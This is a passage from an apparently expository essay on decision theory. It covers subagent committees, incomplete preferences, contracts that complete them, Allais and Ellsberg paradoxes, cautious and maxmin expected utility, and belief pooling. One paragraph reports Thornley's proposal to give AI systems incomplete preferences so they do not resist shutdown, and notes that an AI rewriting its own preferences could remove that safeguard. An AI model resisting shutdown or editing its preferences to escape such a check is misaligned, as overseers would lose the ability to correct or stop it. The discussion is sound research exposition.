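A committee like this can represent any preferences over finitely many options, as long as those preferences contain no cycles. Each member's utility is one dimension, and the agent prefers one option to another only if the first is higher in every dimension. The smallest number of members needed is called the "order dimension" of the preferences, which is two in the pizza example. As with parts that take turns, a committee that fits an agent's behaviour need not correspond to anything inside the agent.

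The same representation can cover preferences that depend on the agent's history. Wentworth imagines someone who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. These preferences are consistent if we treat New York after Washington and New York after Philadelphia as separate states. The person can't move directly between these two states and has no preference between them, so their preferences over all the states are incomplete but contain no cycles.

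Financial markets are Wentworth's main example. A market accepts a trade when it can arrange the trade so that no participant loses by it. Its behaviour depends on who holds the wealth. If a boom enriches the investors most willing to take risks, the market may afterwards hold riskier assets, even if prices return to their earlier level. Participants will not voluntarily give their wealth back, so the market has no preference between one distribution of wealth and another. Nobody can make money by leading such a market through a cycle of trades, yet it has no utility function over goods.

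Wentworth suggested that people may be similar, with internal parts that negotiate and sometimes block each other. His argument covered only outcomes that were certain, and he called extending it to uncertainty "a wide-open problem". The theorem of Dubra and colleagues gives a committee for lotteries with known probabilities, but it assumes independence rather than deriving it from the fact that nobody can exploit the agent.

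### Completing the preferences by contract

Wentworth later rejected the conclusion that such a committee wastes nothing. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that parts with vetoes can often all gain by agreeing in advance to give up some of those vetoes. In their example, David and John must share a pizza, and each can veto any change.

| Utility for | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
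|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any switch from anchovy to pepperoni. If they gave up these two vetoes, they could sometimes move from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, and the pair would have a complete ranking of sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

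Whether this helps them both depends on the offers they expect. Suppose they get only one offer, with a 10 percent chance that they have mushroom and are offered anchovy, and a 30 percent chance that they have anchovy and are offered pepperoni. If they give up both vetoes, David's expected utility changes by 0.1 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = −0.1, so he will refuse.

Wentworth and Lorell solve this problem by randomising the contract. John gives up his veto, but David has only a one-in-three chance of having to give up his, decided by a random draw. Each switch now has a 10 percent chance of happening. David's expected utility changes by 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and John's by −0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.1. The chance of anchovy stays the same, while a 10 percent chance of mushroom becomes a 10 percent chance of pepperoni, which both men prefer.

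The method also works with several offers. Suppose David and John start with cheese and receive three offers, each equally likely to be any of the five pizzas. In the randomised contract, John always gives up his veto on moving from mushroom to anchovy, and David gives up his veto on moving from anchovy to pepperoni with probability 7/9.

| | Final chance of mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | David's expected utility | John's expected utility |
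|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 10.4% | 23.2% | 16.8% | 3.024 | 3.024 |
| Both give up the veto for certain | 5.6% | 29.6% | 15.2% | 3.056 | 3.104 |
| Randomised contract | 5.6% | 28.0% | 16.8% | 3.072 | 3.072 |

The chances of cheese and sausage are the same in every row. The randomised contract moves 4.8 percentage points from mushroom to pepperoni and leaves anchovy unchanged. Here both men would also gain from the certain contract, but John prefers the certain contract and David prefers the randomised one. Wentworth and Lorell accept that choosing between such contracts is a bargaining problem.

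Their general claim concerns what they call strongly incomplete preferences. An agent has these if it prefers some option B to another option A, but cannot rank a third option C against either. The parts can then randomly add a preference for C over A and for B over C, choosing the probabilities so that C stays as likely as before and some of A's probability moves to B. If the agent's preferences are not strongly incomplete, we can treat its unranked options as ties and give it an ordinary utility function. They conclude that only agents that maximise a utility function have no reason to sign another contract.

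Alice and Bob's preferences are strongly incomplete if they can choose among all three places, since they prefer California to Boston but cannot rank Atlanta against either. If they can choose only between Atlanta and Boston, they have no unanimous preference on which to base a contract. Under the argument, the two cities then count as tied, which doesn't help the couple choose.

#### What the contract assumes

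David and John must expect the same offers. If they disagree about how often each offer will come, there may be no probabilities that both of them accept, though they might be able to make up for this with bets or insurance. In the model, they also sign a contract for the sake of future trades, yet never accept a worse pizza in the hope of exchanging it for a better one. Wentworth and Lorell think this combination of foresight and short-sightedness makes sense when something else, such as a designer or evolution, sets the preferences beforehand.

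If the parts do plan ahead while trading, the value of a pizza depends on what they can still exchange it for. A mushroom pizza may be valuable while vegetarians are offering sausage for it, and lose that value after the last offer. Wentworth and Lorell suggest replacing fixed utilities with these changing values and having the parts commit to a policy that responds to new information. They only sketch the argument and leave this extension to others.

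The contract must also be binding. When the pair have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, John would rather use his old veto, just as Bob would rather live in Boston once his job offer has failed. Negotiating may take more effort than the contract is worth, and a part may object to settling disputes by lottery. These obstacles are serious for drives, which cannot sign contracts, but less serious for people who can hire lawyers or for software that can change its own code.

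Even if all the assumptions hold, the contract produces only a ranking of pizzas, which is weaker than a ranking of lotteries that satisfies the VNM axioms. The Pareto frontier argument does give a weighted sum, but the weights may differ between plans.

Wentworth and Lorell conclude that if a market's preferences are strongly incomplete, someone could make money by designing contracts that benefit all the participants and taking a share of the gains. They ask economists who believe that markets have no single utility function why they are not rich yet. One possible answer is that traders have different beliefs and contracts are expensive, both of which the argument assumes away. The argument shows that the parts have a reason to complete their preferences, but not that they will succeed.

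The question also matters for AI safety. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed giving AI systems incomplete preferences so that they would not resist being shut down. If such a system rewrote its preferences to make them complete, this safeguard could disappear. This problem is separate from whether incomplete preferences also leave an agent open to exploitation.

### A lottery better than the status quo when none of its outcomes is

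Contracts and coin tosses both rely on the idea that a gamble can be an improvement even if none of its possible results is. Lederman (2023) questions this idea in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*. Suppose a consumer wants more apples and more oranges but has no settled rate of exchange between them. Let (4, −2) stand for gaining four apples and losing two oranges. The consumer cannot rank either (4, −2) or (−2, 4) against the status quo, (0, 0). A fair coin toss between the two trades yields an average gain of one apple and one orange, which seems better than making no trade. Yet the consumer will end up with one of the two trades, and prefers neither to the status quo.

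The principle behind this doubt is negative dominance: if an agent prefers one lottery to another, it must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Any VNM agent satisfies this. Lederman proves that it conflicts with independence when preferences are incomplete in the way the consumer's are. The proof assumes that the consumer values a gamble on one kind of fruit at its average, and it can use the same numbers as the example:

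1. A fair toss between gaining and losing four apples is as good as the status quo, and so is a fair toss between gaining and losing four oranges. By independence, an equal chance of (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4) is also as good as the status quo.
2. Replace (−4, 0) by (−4, 4) and (0, −4) by (4, −4). Each change adds fruit without taking any away, so by independence the new lottery is better than the status quo.
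3. Group its four outcomes into pairs. An equal chance of (4, 0) and (4, −4) is a gamble on oranges alone, and is as good as (4, −2). An equal chance of (0, 4) and (−4, 4) is as good as (−2, 4).
4. By independence, a fair toss between (4, −2) and (−2, 4) is therefore better than the status quo, although neither outcome is.

Weakening the assumptions does not easily remove the conflict. It persists if the consumer accepts only some exchanges of apples for oranges, dislikes risk, or cares less about each additional apple.

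Lederman keeps negative dominance and weakens independence. In the resulting theory, the consumer values a lottery at its average when all its outcomes can be ranked against each other. A toss between (4, 4) and (−2, −2) is therefore as good as (1, 1), which is better than the status quo. The toss between (4, −2) and (−2, 4) has the same average but is not better than the status quo. Lederman proves that the theory is consistent but has found no simple utility formula for it. The theory also violates independence in ways that the usual explanations, based on caution about risk, do not seem to justify.

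The unanimity rule violates negative dominance. For example, if three options have values of (4, 1), (1, 4) and (2, 2) for two parts, both parts prefer a fair toss between the first two to the third. Under negative dominance, the whole could not act on this shared preference, because neither result of the toss is better than the third option for both parts.

For an agent made of separate parts, this seems a good reason to reject negative dominance. Each part likes the toss because it prefers one of the results to the third option and considers the risk worth taking. If a change needs every part's consent, the result is also stable, because the part that wins the toss can veto a return to the third option. Negative dominance is more persuasive for Lederman's consumer, whose uncertainty about how to compare apples with oranges may not come from two parts that each want something.

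### Choosing when there is no agreement

The main practical problem with unanimity is that it often leaves the choice undecided. If each part independently had an even chance of preferring either of two options, two parts would agree half the time and ten parts would all agree once in 512 cases. Alice and Bob need a way to decide when they disagree, so they need a second rule for those cases.

The simplest response to disagreement is to keep the status quo. This protects every part from losing what it has, and Lederman cites work that uses incomplete preferences to explain why people stick with the status quo. But it makes the couple's home depend on where they already live, and it doesn't help if they have to move. They could instead put off the decision. Aguiar and colleagues mention a model by the economist Gerasimou in which people defer exactly when no option is at least as good as all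 the others. Deferring is reasonable when the parts may learn something that would lead them to agree, but harmful when good options disappear in the meantime.

The agent could instead allow any choice that at least one part supports, which treats disagreements as ties. This is the single-coalition case in Hara and colleagues' theory. The ranking becomes complete, but the ties are not transitive. Suppose one part's utility is the amount of money it gets and another's is the square of that amount. A sure €50 ties with a fair coin toss between €0 and €100, and the toss ties with a sure €60, yet both parts prefer €60 to €50. An agent that switches freely between tied options could go from €60 to the toss and then to €50.

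A weighted sum with positive weights ranks every pair of options without overruling a unanimous preference or violating independence. It brings back the problem of choosing the weights, but an agent that is unsure of them can use a range of plausible weights and act whenever the same option is better under all of them. For example, the couple can choose Boston over Atlanta if they agree that Alice's weight is less than twice Bob's, without settling on an exact figure. When the better option depends on which plausible weights are used, the agent can value each lottery at the sure amount that its most cautious part would accept in exchange. This gives a complete ranking of lotteries over money, but the ranking usually violates independence.

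## Cautious and optimistic parts in theories of risk

An agent that values every lottery as its most cautious part does will usually violate independence, as many people do. Since the 1950s, economists have devised theories to describe such people, and we can read several of the theories' formulas as rules for combining parts. Unlike Alice and Bob, these parts all want the same outcomes, but they disagree about how much risk to accept or how likely each outcome is.

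### Allais's choices

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais proposed two choices. The first is between $1 million for certain and a lottery with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. The second is between an 11 percent chance of $1 million and a 10 percent chance of $5 million. People typically take the sure million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second.

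No utility function fits both choices. If winning nothing has utility 0, someone who prefers the sure million has

u($1M) > 0.89 × u($1M) + 0.1 × u($5M)

Subtracting 0.89 × u($1M) from both sides gives 0.11 × u($1M) > 0.1 × u($5M), so this person should also prefer the 11 percent chance of $1 million. The subtraction relies on independence, which implies that a component shared by both options makes no difference to which one is preferred. The shared component is an 89 percent chance of $1 million in the original pair and an 89 percent chance of nothing in the other pair.

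Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published a simpler version in 1979. Option A is $3,000 for certain, and B is an 80 percent chance of $4,000. C is a 25 percent chance of $3,000, and D is a 20 percent chance of $4,000. C and D are A and B with the chances of winning divided by four, so anyone who prefers A to B should prefer C to D. Of 95 subjects, 80 percent chose A over B, 65 percent chose D over C, and more than half chose both A and D.

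Random error complicates this evidence. Cutting the probabilities also shrinks the difference in expected utility between the options, so people who sometimes make mistakes may make more of them when choosing between C and D. A group of expected utility maximisers who all prefer A and C could then choose A more often than C. *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2024) avoided comparing how often people chose each option by asking 900 participants to value the options. It found no systematic preference of the kind Kahneman and Tversky described.

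Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that errors can bias valuations too. They count the effect only where most people choose A over B and most choose D over C, a pattern that expected utility with errors does not produce under a wide range of assumptions. By this test, 41 percent of 143 earlier experiments show the effect and 7 percent show its reverse. In the data from McGranaghan and colleagues, both figures are 10 percent. But McGranaghan and colleagues used a much wider range of prizes and probabilities, which makes their data weaker evidence against the effect than it seems. When Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated a person who follows prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's rival to expected utility, only 383 of 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities produced the effect. The effect seems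 to be real, but whether an experiment finds it depends on the prizes and probabilities used.

### The lowest sure amount

In *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015) give the agent a set U of utility functions for money. Each function u has a certainty equivalent for a lottery L, which is the sure amount that u ranks as exactly as good as L. The agent values the lottery at the lowest of these amounts:

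V(L) = the minimum, over all u in U, of u⁻¹(EU_u(L))

For example, an agent might face an even chance of $100 or nothing, with one part that has linear utility and another that has square-root utility. The linear part's certainty equivalent is $50. The square-root part's is $25, because its expected utility is ½ × √100 = 5, which is the utility of $25. The whole therefore values the lottery at $25, the lower of the two.

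The theory replaces independence with a weaker axiom called negative certainty independence. If a lottery is at least as good as a sure amount, it must remain so when both are mixed in the same proportions with any third lottery. Someone who prefers B to the sure $3,000 must therefore prefer D to C. Someone who prefers the sure $3,000 may still prefer D to C, because C no longer offers certainty. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that preferences over lotteries for money have the cautious form exactly when they are complete, transitive and continuous, favour more money over less, and satisfy this axiom.

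A linear part and a square-root part can't produce the choice of A and D. The square-root part always gives the lower amount, so the whole has the same preferences as that part and satisfies independence. The reversal requires two parts, each more cautious than the other about some gambles. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues give an example in which one part has the utility function −e^(−0.0002x) and the other has x^0.8.

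| Option | Exponential part's sure amount | Power part's sure amount | Value to the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: $3,000 for certain | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| B: 80% chance of $4,000 | $2,904 | $3,026 | $2,904 |
| C: 25% chance of $3,000 | $598 | $530 | $530 |
| D: 20% chance of $4,000 | $583 | $535 | $535 |

Each part is consistent. The exponential part prefers A and C, and the power part prefers B and D. The whole chooses A and D because it follows the exponential part on the first pair and the power part on the second.

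The power part is more cautious than the exponential part about sums below $1,000 and less cautious about larger sums. So if every prize is below $1,000, the whole agent behaves like the power part alone and never makes Allais's choices. This fits the well-established finding that people make these choices much less often when the stakes are small.

The rule doesn't need a common scale for the parts' utilities, because every part's valuation is in money. An earlier rule by the economist Fabio Maccheroni takes the lowest expected utility instead of the lowest certainty equivalent. His rule depends on how the utilities are scaled, and it doesn't make certainty especially appealing, because the parts can assign different utilities even to a sure amount.

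Stating valuations in money works only if all the parts agree that more money is better. Alice and Bob rank the cities in opposite orders, so they can't use the rule to choose one, but they could use it for their joint savings. If either of them can veto swapping a sure sum for an investment, they will make the swap exactly when the lower of their two certainty equivalents is at least as large as the sum. This is the unanimity rule with an added instruction for cases of disagreement, which Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues phrase as "when in doubt, go with certainty". They prove that the cautious rule is the only way to complete the parts' shared preferences that follows this instruction.

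Like unanimity, the rule also has the weakness of ignoring how much support a part has. Suppose we add a third part with utility x^0.1. Its certainty equivalent for the even chance of $100 is $100 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 10 cents, so the whole now values the lottery at 10 cents. If the parts are moral theories or drives, the most cautious one determines the value of the lottery, however little the agent trusts it.

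### Ellsberg's urn and the gloomiest belief

Allais's lotteries have known probabilities. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described choices in which the probabilities are unknown, a situation economists call ambiguity. Suppose an urn contains red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people prefer a bet that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads to one that pays $100 if a ball drawn from the urn is red, and they also prefer the coin to the same bet on black. These preferences imply that red and black each have a probability below one half. But the two probabilities must add up to one, so no single set of probabilities fits both preferences.

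These choices also conflict with independence. Suppose someone finds a bet on red and a bet on black equally good, and lets a coin decide which bet to make. Whatever the urn contains, they then have a one-half chance of winning. Independence implies that this mixture is no better than either bet, but people who dislike ambiguity prefer it.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's maxmin expected utility (1989) gives the agent one utility function and a set P of probability distributions. A bet f is worth its expected utility under the least favourable distribution:

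V(f) = the minimum, over all p in P, of E_p[u(f)]

If the probability of red can be anywhere from 1/4 to 3/4 and utility is linear, a bet that pays $100 on red is worth $25, because the least favourable probability of red is 1/4. The same bet on black is also worth $25, because the least favourable probability of red is then 3/4. Letting a fair coin choose the colour is worth $50 whatever the probability of red is.

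The theory keeps independence only for mixtures with prospects that do not depend on the urn, such as a sure amount or a coin toss. It adds an axiom called uncertainty aversion, under which a mixture of two equally good bets is never worse than either bet. The parts are beliefs that share one utility function, and the whole agent evaluates each bet by the belief that gives it the lowest expected utility.

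### An optimist and a pessimist

People do not always dislike ambiguity. In experiments with an urn that may contain balls of ten colours, most subjects prefer a 50 percent chance of $10 to a bet that pays $10 if the ball drawn is one of five named colours. But many prefer a bet on one named colour to a 10 percent chance of $10. Maxmin expected utility cannot explain both choices if the subjects treat all the colours alike. The ten single-colour bets are then equally good, and choosing among them at random gives a 10 percent chance of winning. Under uncertainty aversion, the known 10 percent chance must therefore be at least as good as any single-colour bet.

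Chandrasekher, Frick and colleagues (2022), in *Dual-Self Representations of Ambiguity Preferences*, drop uncertainty aversion and keep the rest of Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms. They prove that the agent then behaves as if it contained an optimist and a pessimist. The optimist picks a set of beliefs from a fixed collection, and the pessimist picks a belief from that set:

V(f) = the maximum, over all sets P in the collection, of the minimum, over all p in P, of E_p[u(f)]

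If the collection contains only one set, the optimist has no choice to make and the rule is maxmin expected utility. If every set contains only one belief, the pessimist has no choice to make and the agent evaluates each bet using the belief most favorable to it.

For example, suppose the whole forms its beliefs about the ten colours by averaging three distributions, giving weight 0.5 to equal chances for all colours, 0.15 to a distribution the optimist chooses, and 0.35 to one the pessimist chooses. For a bet on five colours, the optimist puts all its weight on them and the pessimist puts none. The probability of winning is then 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.4, so with linear utility the bet is worth $4, less than a 50 percent chance of $10. For a single colour the probability is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.2, so that bet is worth $2, more than a 10 percent chance. A bet on three colours is worth $3, the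 same as a 30 percent chance.

How much influence each self has depends on how much the optimist's sets overlap. If some belief belongs to every set, the pessimist can always choose it, so no bet is worth more than its value under that belief. In the example, any three of the sets share a belief but some groups of four do not, so the optimist prevails only on bets on one or two colours.

The model can also describe people whose attitude to ambiguity depends on what they are betting on. Some investors dislike ambiguity about foreign shares but welcome it about domestic ones, perhaps because they feel more competent at home. Chandrasekher and colleagues represent this by letting the pessimist control beliefs about the foreign market and the optimist control beliefs about the domestic one.

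Xia's *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2020) also describes a game in which one self moves first and the other responds. In *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst* (2024), by contrast, the agent ranks one option above another only if its optimistic and pessimistic selves agree. If the pessimist values a bet on red at $25 and the optimist values it at $75, the agent cannot rank the bet against a sure $50. The bargaining solutions in Nakamura's family have the same two-stage structure as the game between the optimist and the pessimist, but they use weighted products of the players' gains instead of expected utilities.

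### Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), defends a rule for a single agent with one utility function and one set of probabilities. The agent also has a risk function r, which turns the probability of doing at least so well into a weight between 0 and 1. With the outcomes ordered from worst (x₁) to best (xₙ), and qᵢ standing for the chance of getting xᵢ or something better, a lottery's value is

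u(x₁) + r(q₂) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(qₙ) × [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

The agent is sure to do at least as well as the worst outcome, so it starts with that outcome's utility and adds each possible improvement multiplied by its weight, r(q). If r(q) = q, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(q) = q², unlikely improvements count for much less. With linear utility, an even chance of $100 or nothing is then worth $0 + 0.25 × $100 = $25.

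The formula has the same form as rank-dependent utility, which the economist John Quiggin published in 1982. Economists usually interpret r as a distortion of probability, but Buchak takes it to measure how much the agent cares about a chance of doing better. Rank-dependent theories require independence only among options that rank the possible circumstances in the same order from worst to best.

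With r(q) = q², Buchak's rule can produce Allais's original choices. Suppose $5 million has twice the utility of $1 million. The sure million is worth 1, and the alternative is worth 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901. The 11 percent chance of $1 million is worth 0.0121, and the 10 percent chance of $5 million is worth 0.02. Squaring cannot produce the choices in Kahneman and Tversky's version, because C has one-sixteenth the weight of the sure $3,000 and D has one-sixteenth the weight of B, so the preference cannot reverse. But r(q) = (q + q²)/2 can produce them, even with linear utility. B is then worth $2,880, less than the sure $3,000, while D is worth $480 and C about $469.

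Under Buchak's rule, an agent never prefers a lottery to both of its outcomes, as it can when its parts bargain. The value of a lottery with two outcomes is the utility of the worse outcome plus a fraction of the difference between the two utilities, so it cannot exceed the utility of the better outcome. For Alice and Bob, the rule would start from a single utility for each city, so any conflict between the spouses would have to be settled first, and tossing a coin between Atlanta and Boston could not be better than both cities. When r makes the agent cautious, as r(q) = q² does, the agent is also averse to mixing lotteries, whereas a cautious expected utility maximiser may prefer a mixture of two equally good lotteries to either one.

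Buchak's theory does not require an agent to have parts, but we could add a pessimistic part that may move probability from better outcomes to worse ones, within limits set by r. For r(q) = q², this part could lower an even chance of winning to one in four, and the lottery would again be worth $25.

### Whether the selves exist

A person who values a 50% chance of $100 at $25 might have square-root utility, a part with square-root utility that overrules a part with linear utility, or linear utility and Buchak's risk function. More observations can distinguish these theories, but they cannot establish that the parts a theory describes exist.

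Chandrasekher and colleagues show that their representation is not the only way to describe an agent's choices. The pessimist can move first instead of the optimist if we change the collection of sets to suit. Different collections can also produce the same choices. We can equally well describe the agent as a single self who chooses the most favourable available attitude to ambiguity. An agent's choices do determine which beliefs ever matter and which belong to every set, but these facts describe its pattern of choice and don't show how many selves produced it.

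Cautious expected utility has the same limitation. If we add a part that is always less cautious than an existing one, no choice changes. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also prove that someone who is unsure how to compare lotteries and resolves the doubt cautiously makes the same choices as someone who was never in doubt and satisfies their axioms.

Recent experiments cast doubt even on the weaker claim that people choose as if they had such selves. In *A Systematic Test of the Independence Axiom Near Certainty*, Jain and Nielsen found that violations of independence near certainty went against the attraction to sure things much more often than with it. Negative certainty independence rules out violations that go against it. In three experiments reported in *Testing Axiomatizations of Ambiguity Aversion*, Chen and Schonger replaced a lottery inside an ambiguous bet with the sure amount that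 the subject had valued equally. Maxmin and rank-dependent theories imply that the subject should be indifferent to the replacement, and the results were evidence against this.

In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) tested 2,102 people with a wide range of probabilities. One set of options included a sure $27, a 90 percent chance of $35, and a mixture that gave the sure amount nine times in ten and the lottery otherwise. Under cautious expected utility, someone who finds the first two equally good must find the mixture equally good. Participants liked such mixtures across much of the range. They also showed a modest version of Kahneman and Tversky's effect and a pronounced reversal of Allais's original one. Neither cautious expected utility nor the standard versions of rank-dependent utility allow this combination. It was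 the most common pattern among individuals, but it accounted for only 15 percent of observations, so no single theory is likely to fit everyone.

Garrabrant's geometric ranking does better in one respect, because it predicts both the liking for mixtures and the reversal of Allais's original effect if every part assigns zero utility to winning nothing and the parts have different attitudes to risk. It does not predict Kahneman and Tversky's effect, because dividing every chance of winning by four also divides every option's score by four, which leaves the order of the options unchanged.

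The evidence for the selves would be stronger if they predicted behavior other than the choices used to infer them. In *Caution and Reference Effects*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2022) argue that uncertainty about which utility function to use, combined with caution, also explains loss aversion and the endowment effect, in which people demand more to give up an object than they would pay to get it. If so, the disagreement between parts inferred from a person's choices among lotteries should predict the gap between that person's buying and selling prices. One could also ask people how much a lottery is worth to them. Someone might say that an even chance of $10,000 is worth somewhere between $3,500 and $4,500. If the theory describes how they decide, they should refuse to pay more than $3,500, and their choices among other lotteries should follow the bottom of the range they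 give for each.

Experimenters could test whether the optimist and the pessimist are separate mechanisms by trying to change one without the other. In the ten-colour example, shifting 0.1 of the weight from the pessimist to equal chances raises the value of the five-colour bet from $4 to $4.50 and that of the one-colour bet from $2 to $2.10. Shifting 0.1 from equal chances to the optimist instead also raises the five-colour bet to $4.50, but it raises the one-colour bet to $2.90. If a drug that reduces anxiety reliably produced the first pattern and a run of good luck the second, the optimist and the pessimist would be more than a way of writing the axioms.

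## Combining parts that hold different beliefs

The optimist and the pessimist want the same outcomes but hold different beliefs, while Alice and Bob want different outcomes but have so far used the same probabilities. Parts can differ in both ways at once, as a hopeful drive and an anxious one often do. Harsanyi's theorem does not cover such parts, because it assumes that all parts use the same probabilities.

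### Agreement for opposite reasons

Suppose Alice and Bob could rent a lakeside cottage on Saturday. If it rains, Alice would enjoy reading by the fire there, but if it is dry, she would much rather be in her own garden. Bob would enjoy swimming there, but only if it is dry. Alice thinks the chance of rain is 0.8, and Bob thinks it is 0.4. The table lists their utilities relative to staying at home.

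| | If it rains | If it is dry | Expected utility on own forecast | Expected utility if the chance of rain is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | −3 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Bob | −1 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

Both spouses want to go. But if they average their forecasts, going to the cottage has a negative expected utility for each of them, so staying at home has the higher weighted sum of utilities, whatever the weights. The combined agent therefore stays at home, although both its parts prefer to go.

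The sum would favour the cottage this weekend if the couple compromised on a forecast above 0.75 and gave Alice enough weight. But the same conflict would then arise on other weekends with different stakes. The couple can rule it out for all possible stakes only by adopting one spouse's forecast and giving the other spouse's utilities no weight.

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, proved a general result of this kind. They assumed that:

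- the group's probabilities depend only on its members' probabilities, and its utilities only on its members' utilities;
- the group adopts any belief that all its members share;
- the group never chooses an option if another is better for every member, as each member judges it.

The only way to satisfy all these conditions is to let one member dictate the group's beliefs. Mongin reached a similar conclusion in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1995), using the statistician Leonard Savage's framework, which derives an agent's probabilities and utilities from its choices. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler cite both works as showing that Harsanyi's theorem has no counterpart in such models if the whole must respect unanimous preferences and no part may be a dictator.

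The cottage example also suggests a solution, because the couple's agreement is a weak reason to go. Their forecasts can't both be right, and each expects to enjoy weather that would disappoint the other. If their utilities count equally, the trip brings no net benefit in the rain and a net loss on a dry day. Gilboa and colleagues therefore require the whole to respect a shared preference only when it does not depend on a disagreement about probabilities. They prove that the whole's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the parts' utilities, and its beliefs a weighted average of the parts' beliefs.

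### Two ways to merge beliefs

Such an average of probability distributions is called a linear pool. The main alternative is the logarithmic pool, which multiplies the distributions instead. If part i has the distribution Pᵢ and weight βᵢ, and the weights add up to 1, the two pools give an outcome o the probabilities

Linear: P(o) = β₁P₁(o) + … + βₙPₙ(o)

Logarithmic: P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ ÷ Z

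where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If any part with positive weight gives an outcome probability zero, so does the logarithmic pool. A linear pool allows no such veto.

The pools also differ in how they respond to evidence. Suppose Alice and Bob divide rain into drizzle and storms.

| | Dry | Drizzle | Storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Bob | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
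| Linear pool, equal weights | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

They then hear rain on the roof. Alice now gives drizzle a probability of 0.75 and Bob gives it 0.25, so the average of their new beliefs is 0.5. If they had pooled their beliefs first and then updated, they would have reached 0.35/0.6, or about 0.58. The linear pool's result therefore depends on whether the couple pool or update first, while the logarithmic pool gives 0.5 either way.

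*Groupthink* (Buchak and two co-authors, 2014) argues that a group should update its probabilities as a single rational agent would, because otherwise someone could offer it a series of bets that guarantees it a loss. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) also requires the group to maximise expected utility. Given continuity and a minimal respect for shared preferences, the only rules that meet both requirements combine utilities linearly and beliefs geometrically, with the beliefs combined as in a logarithmic pool.

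Under such a rule, the couple still stays home on Saturday. The logarithmic pool of their forecasts gives rain a probability of about 0.62, and at that probability the cottage is bad for both of them. The pool also depends on how finely they describe the weather. If they distinguish drizzle from storms, the pooled probability of rain falls to about 0.59, even though neither spouse's own probability of rain has changed. A linear pool gives 0.6 in both cases.

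### Weights that follow the evidence

The linear pool's answer of 0.58 is an average of 0.75 and 0.25 in which Alice's belief has twice the weight of Bob's. Updating the pool gave her belief more weight because she had given rain twice the probability that he had. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, found that the weights on the parts' utilities must shift in the same way if the whole is to pursue every gain that its parts agree on.

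Critch considers two players who build a machine to act for both of them, such as a couple buying a household robot. They choose a plan that tells the machine what to do after anything it might observe, and each player judges the plan by their own beliefs. If the machine can choose between plans at random, a plan is Pareto-optimal exactly when, after any observations, it maximises

w₁ × P₁(observations) × EU₁ + w₂ × P₂(observations) × EU₂

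for some fixed starting weights w₁ and w₂. P₁(observations) is the probability that player 1 initially gave to what the machine has since observed, given its actions. EU₁ is player 1's expected utility from now on, according to player 1's own updated beliefs.

By the frontier argument for weighted sums, every Pareto-optimal plan maximises w₁EU₁ + w₂EU₂, where EU₁ and EU₂ are the players' initial expected utilities. Each is an average over possible observations, weighted by that player's own probabilities. The expression above is therefore the part of the sum that depends on what the machine does after a particular observation. If the players have the same beliefs, they assign each observation the same probability, so these probabilities don't affect the choice, leaving Harsanyi's fixed weights.

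For example, suppose Alice and Bob will have ten cakes to divide tomorrow. Each person's utility is the square root of the number of cakes they get, and they start with equal weights. Neither cares about the weather, but Alice thinks the probability of rain is 0.8 and Bob thinks it is 0.4.

| Weather | Alice's weight : Bob's weight | Alice's cakes | Bob's cakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.8 : 0.4 = 2 : 1 | 8 | 2 |
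| Dry | 0.2 : 0.6 = 1 : 3 | 1 | 9 |

Alice expects a utility of 0.8√8 + 0.2√1, or about 2.46, and Bob expects 0.4√2 + 0.6√9, or about 2.37. An even split would give each of them √5, or about 2.24. In effect, they have bet cakes on the weather. With fixed weights, the division would be the same in any weather, and they would need about 11.7 cakes for both to be as well off as they are with the bet.

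In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) give an example in which a cake is worth 30 to whoever gets all of it, or 20 to each person if two people share it equally. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green. If Alice gets the whole cake when it is red and Bob gets it when it is green, each expects 27. A robot that gives Alice and Bob fixed weights can never give both of them that much. It shares the cake if Alice has between one-third and two-thirds of the weight, and outside that range it gives the whole cake to the person with more weight, whatever its colour. At exactly one-third or two-thirds, it may either share the cake or give it all to the person with more weight, so the other person expects at most 20.

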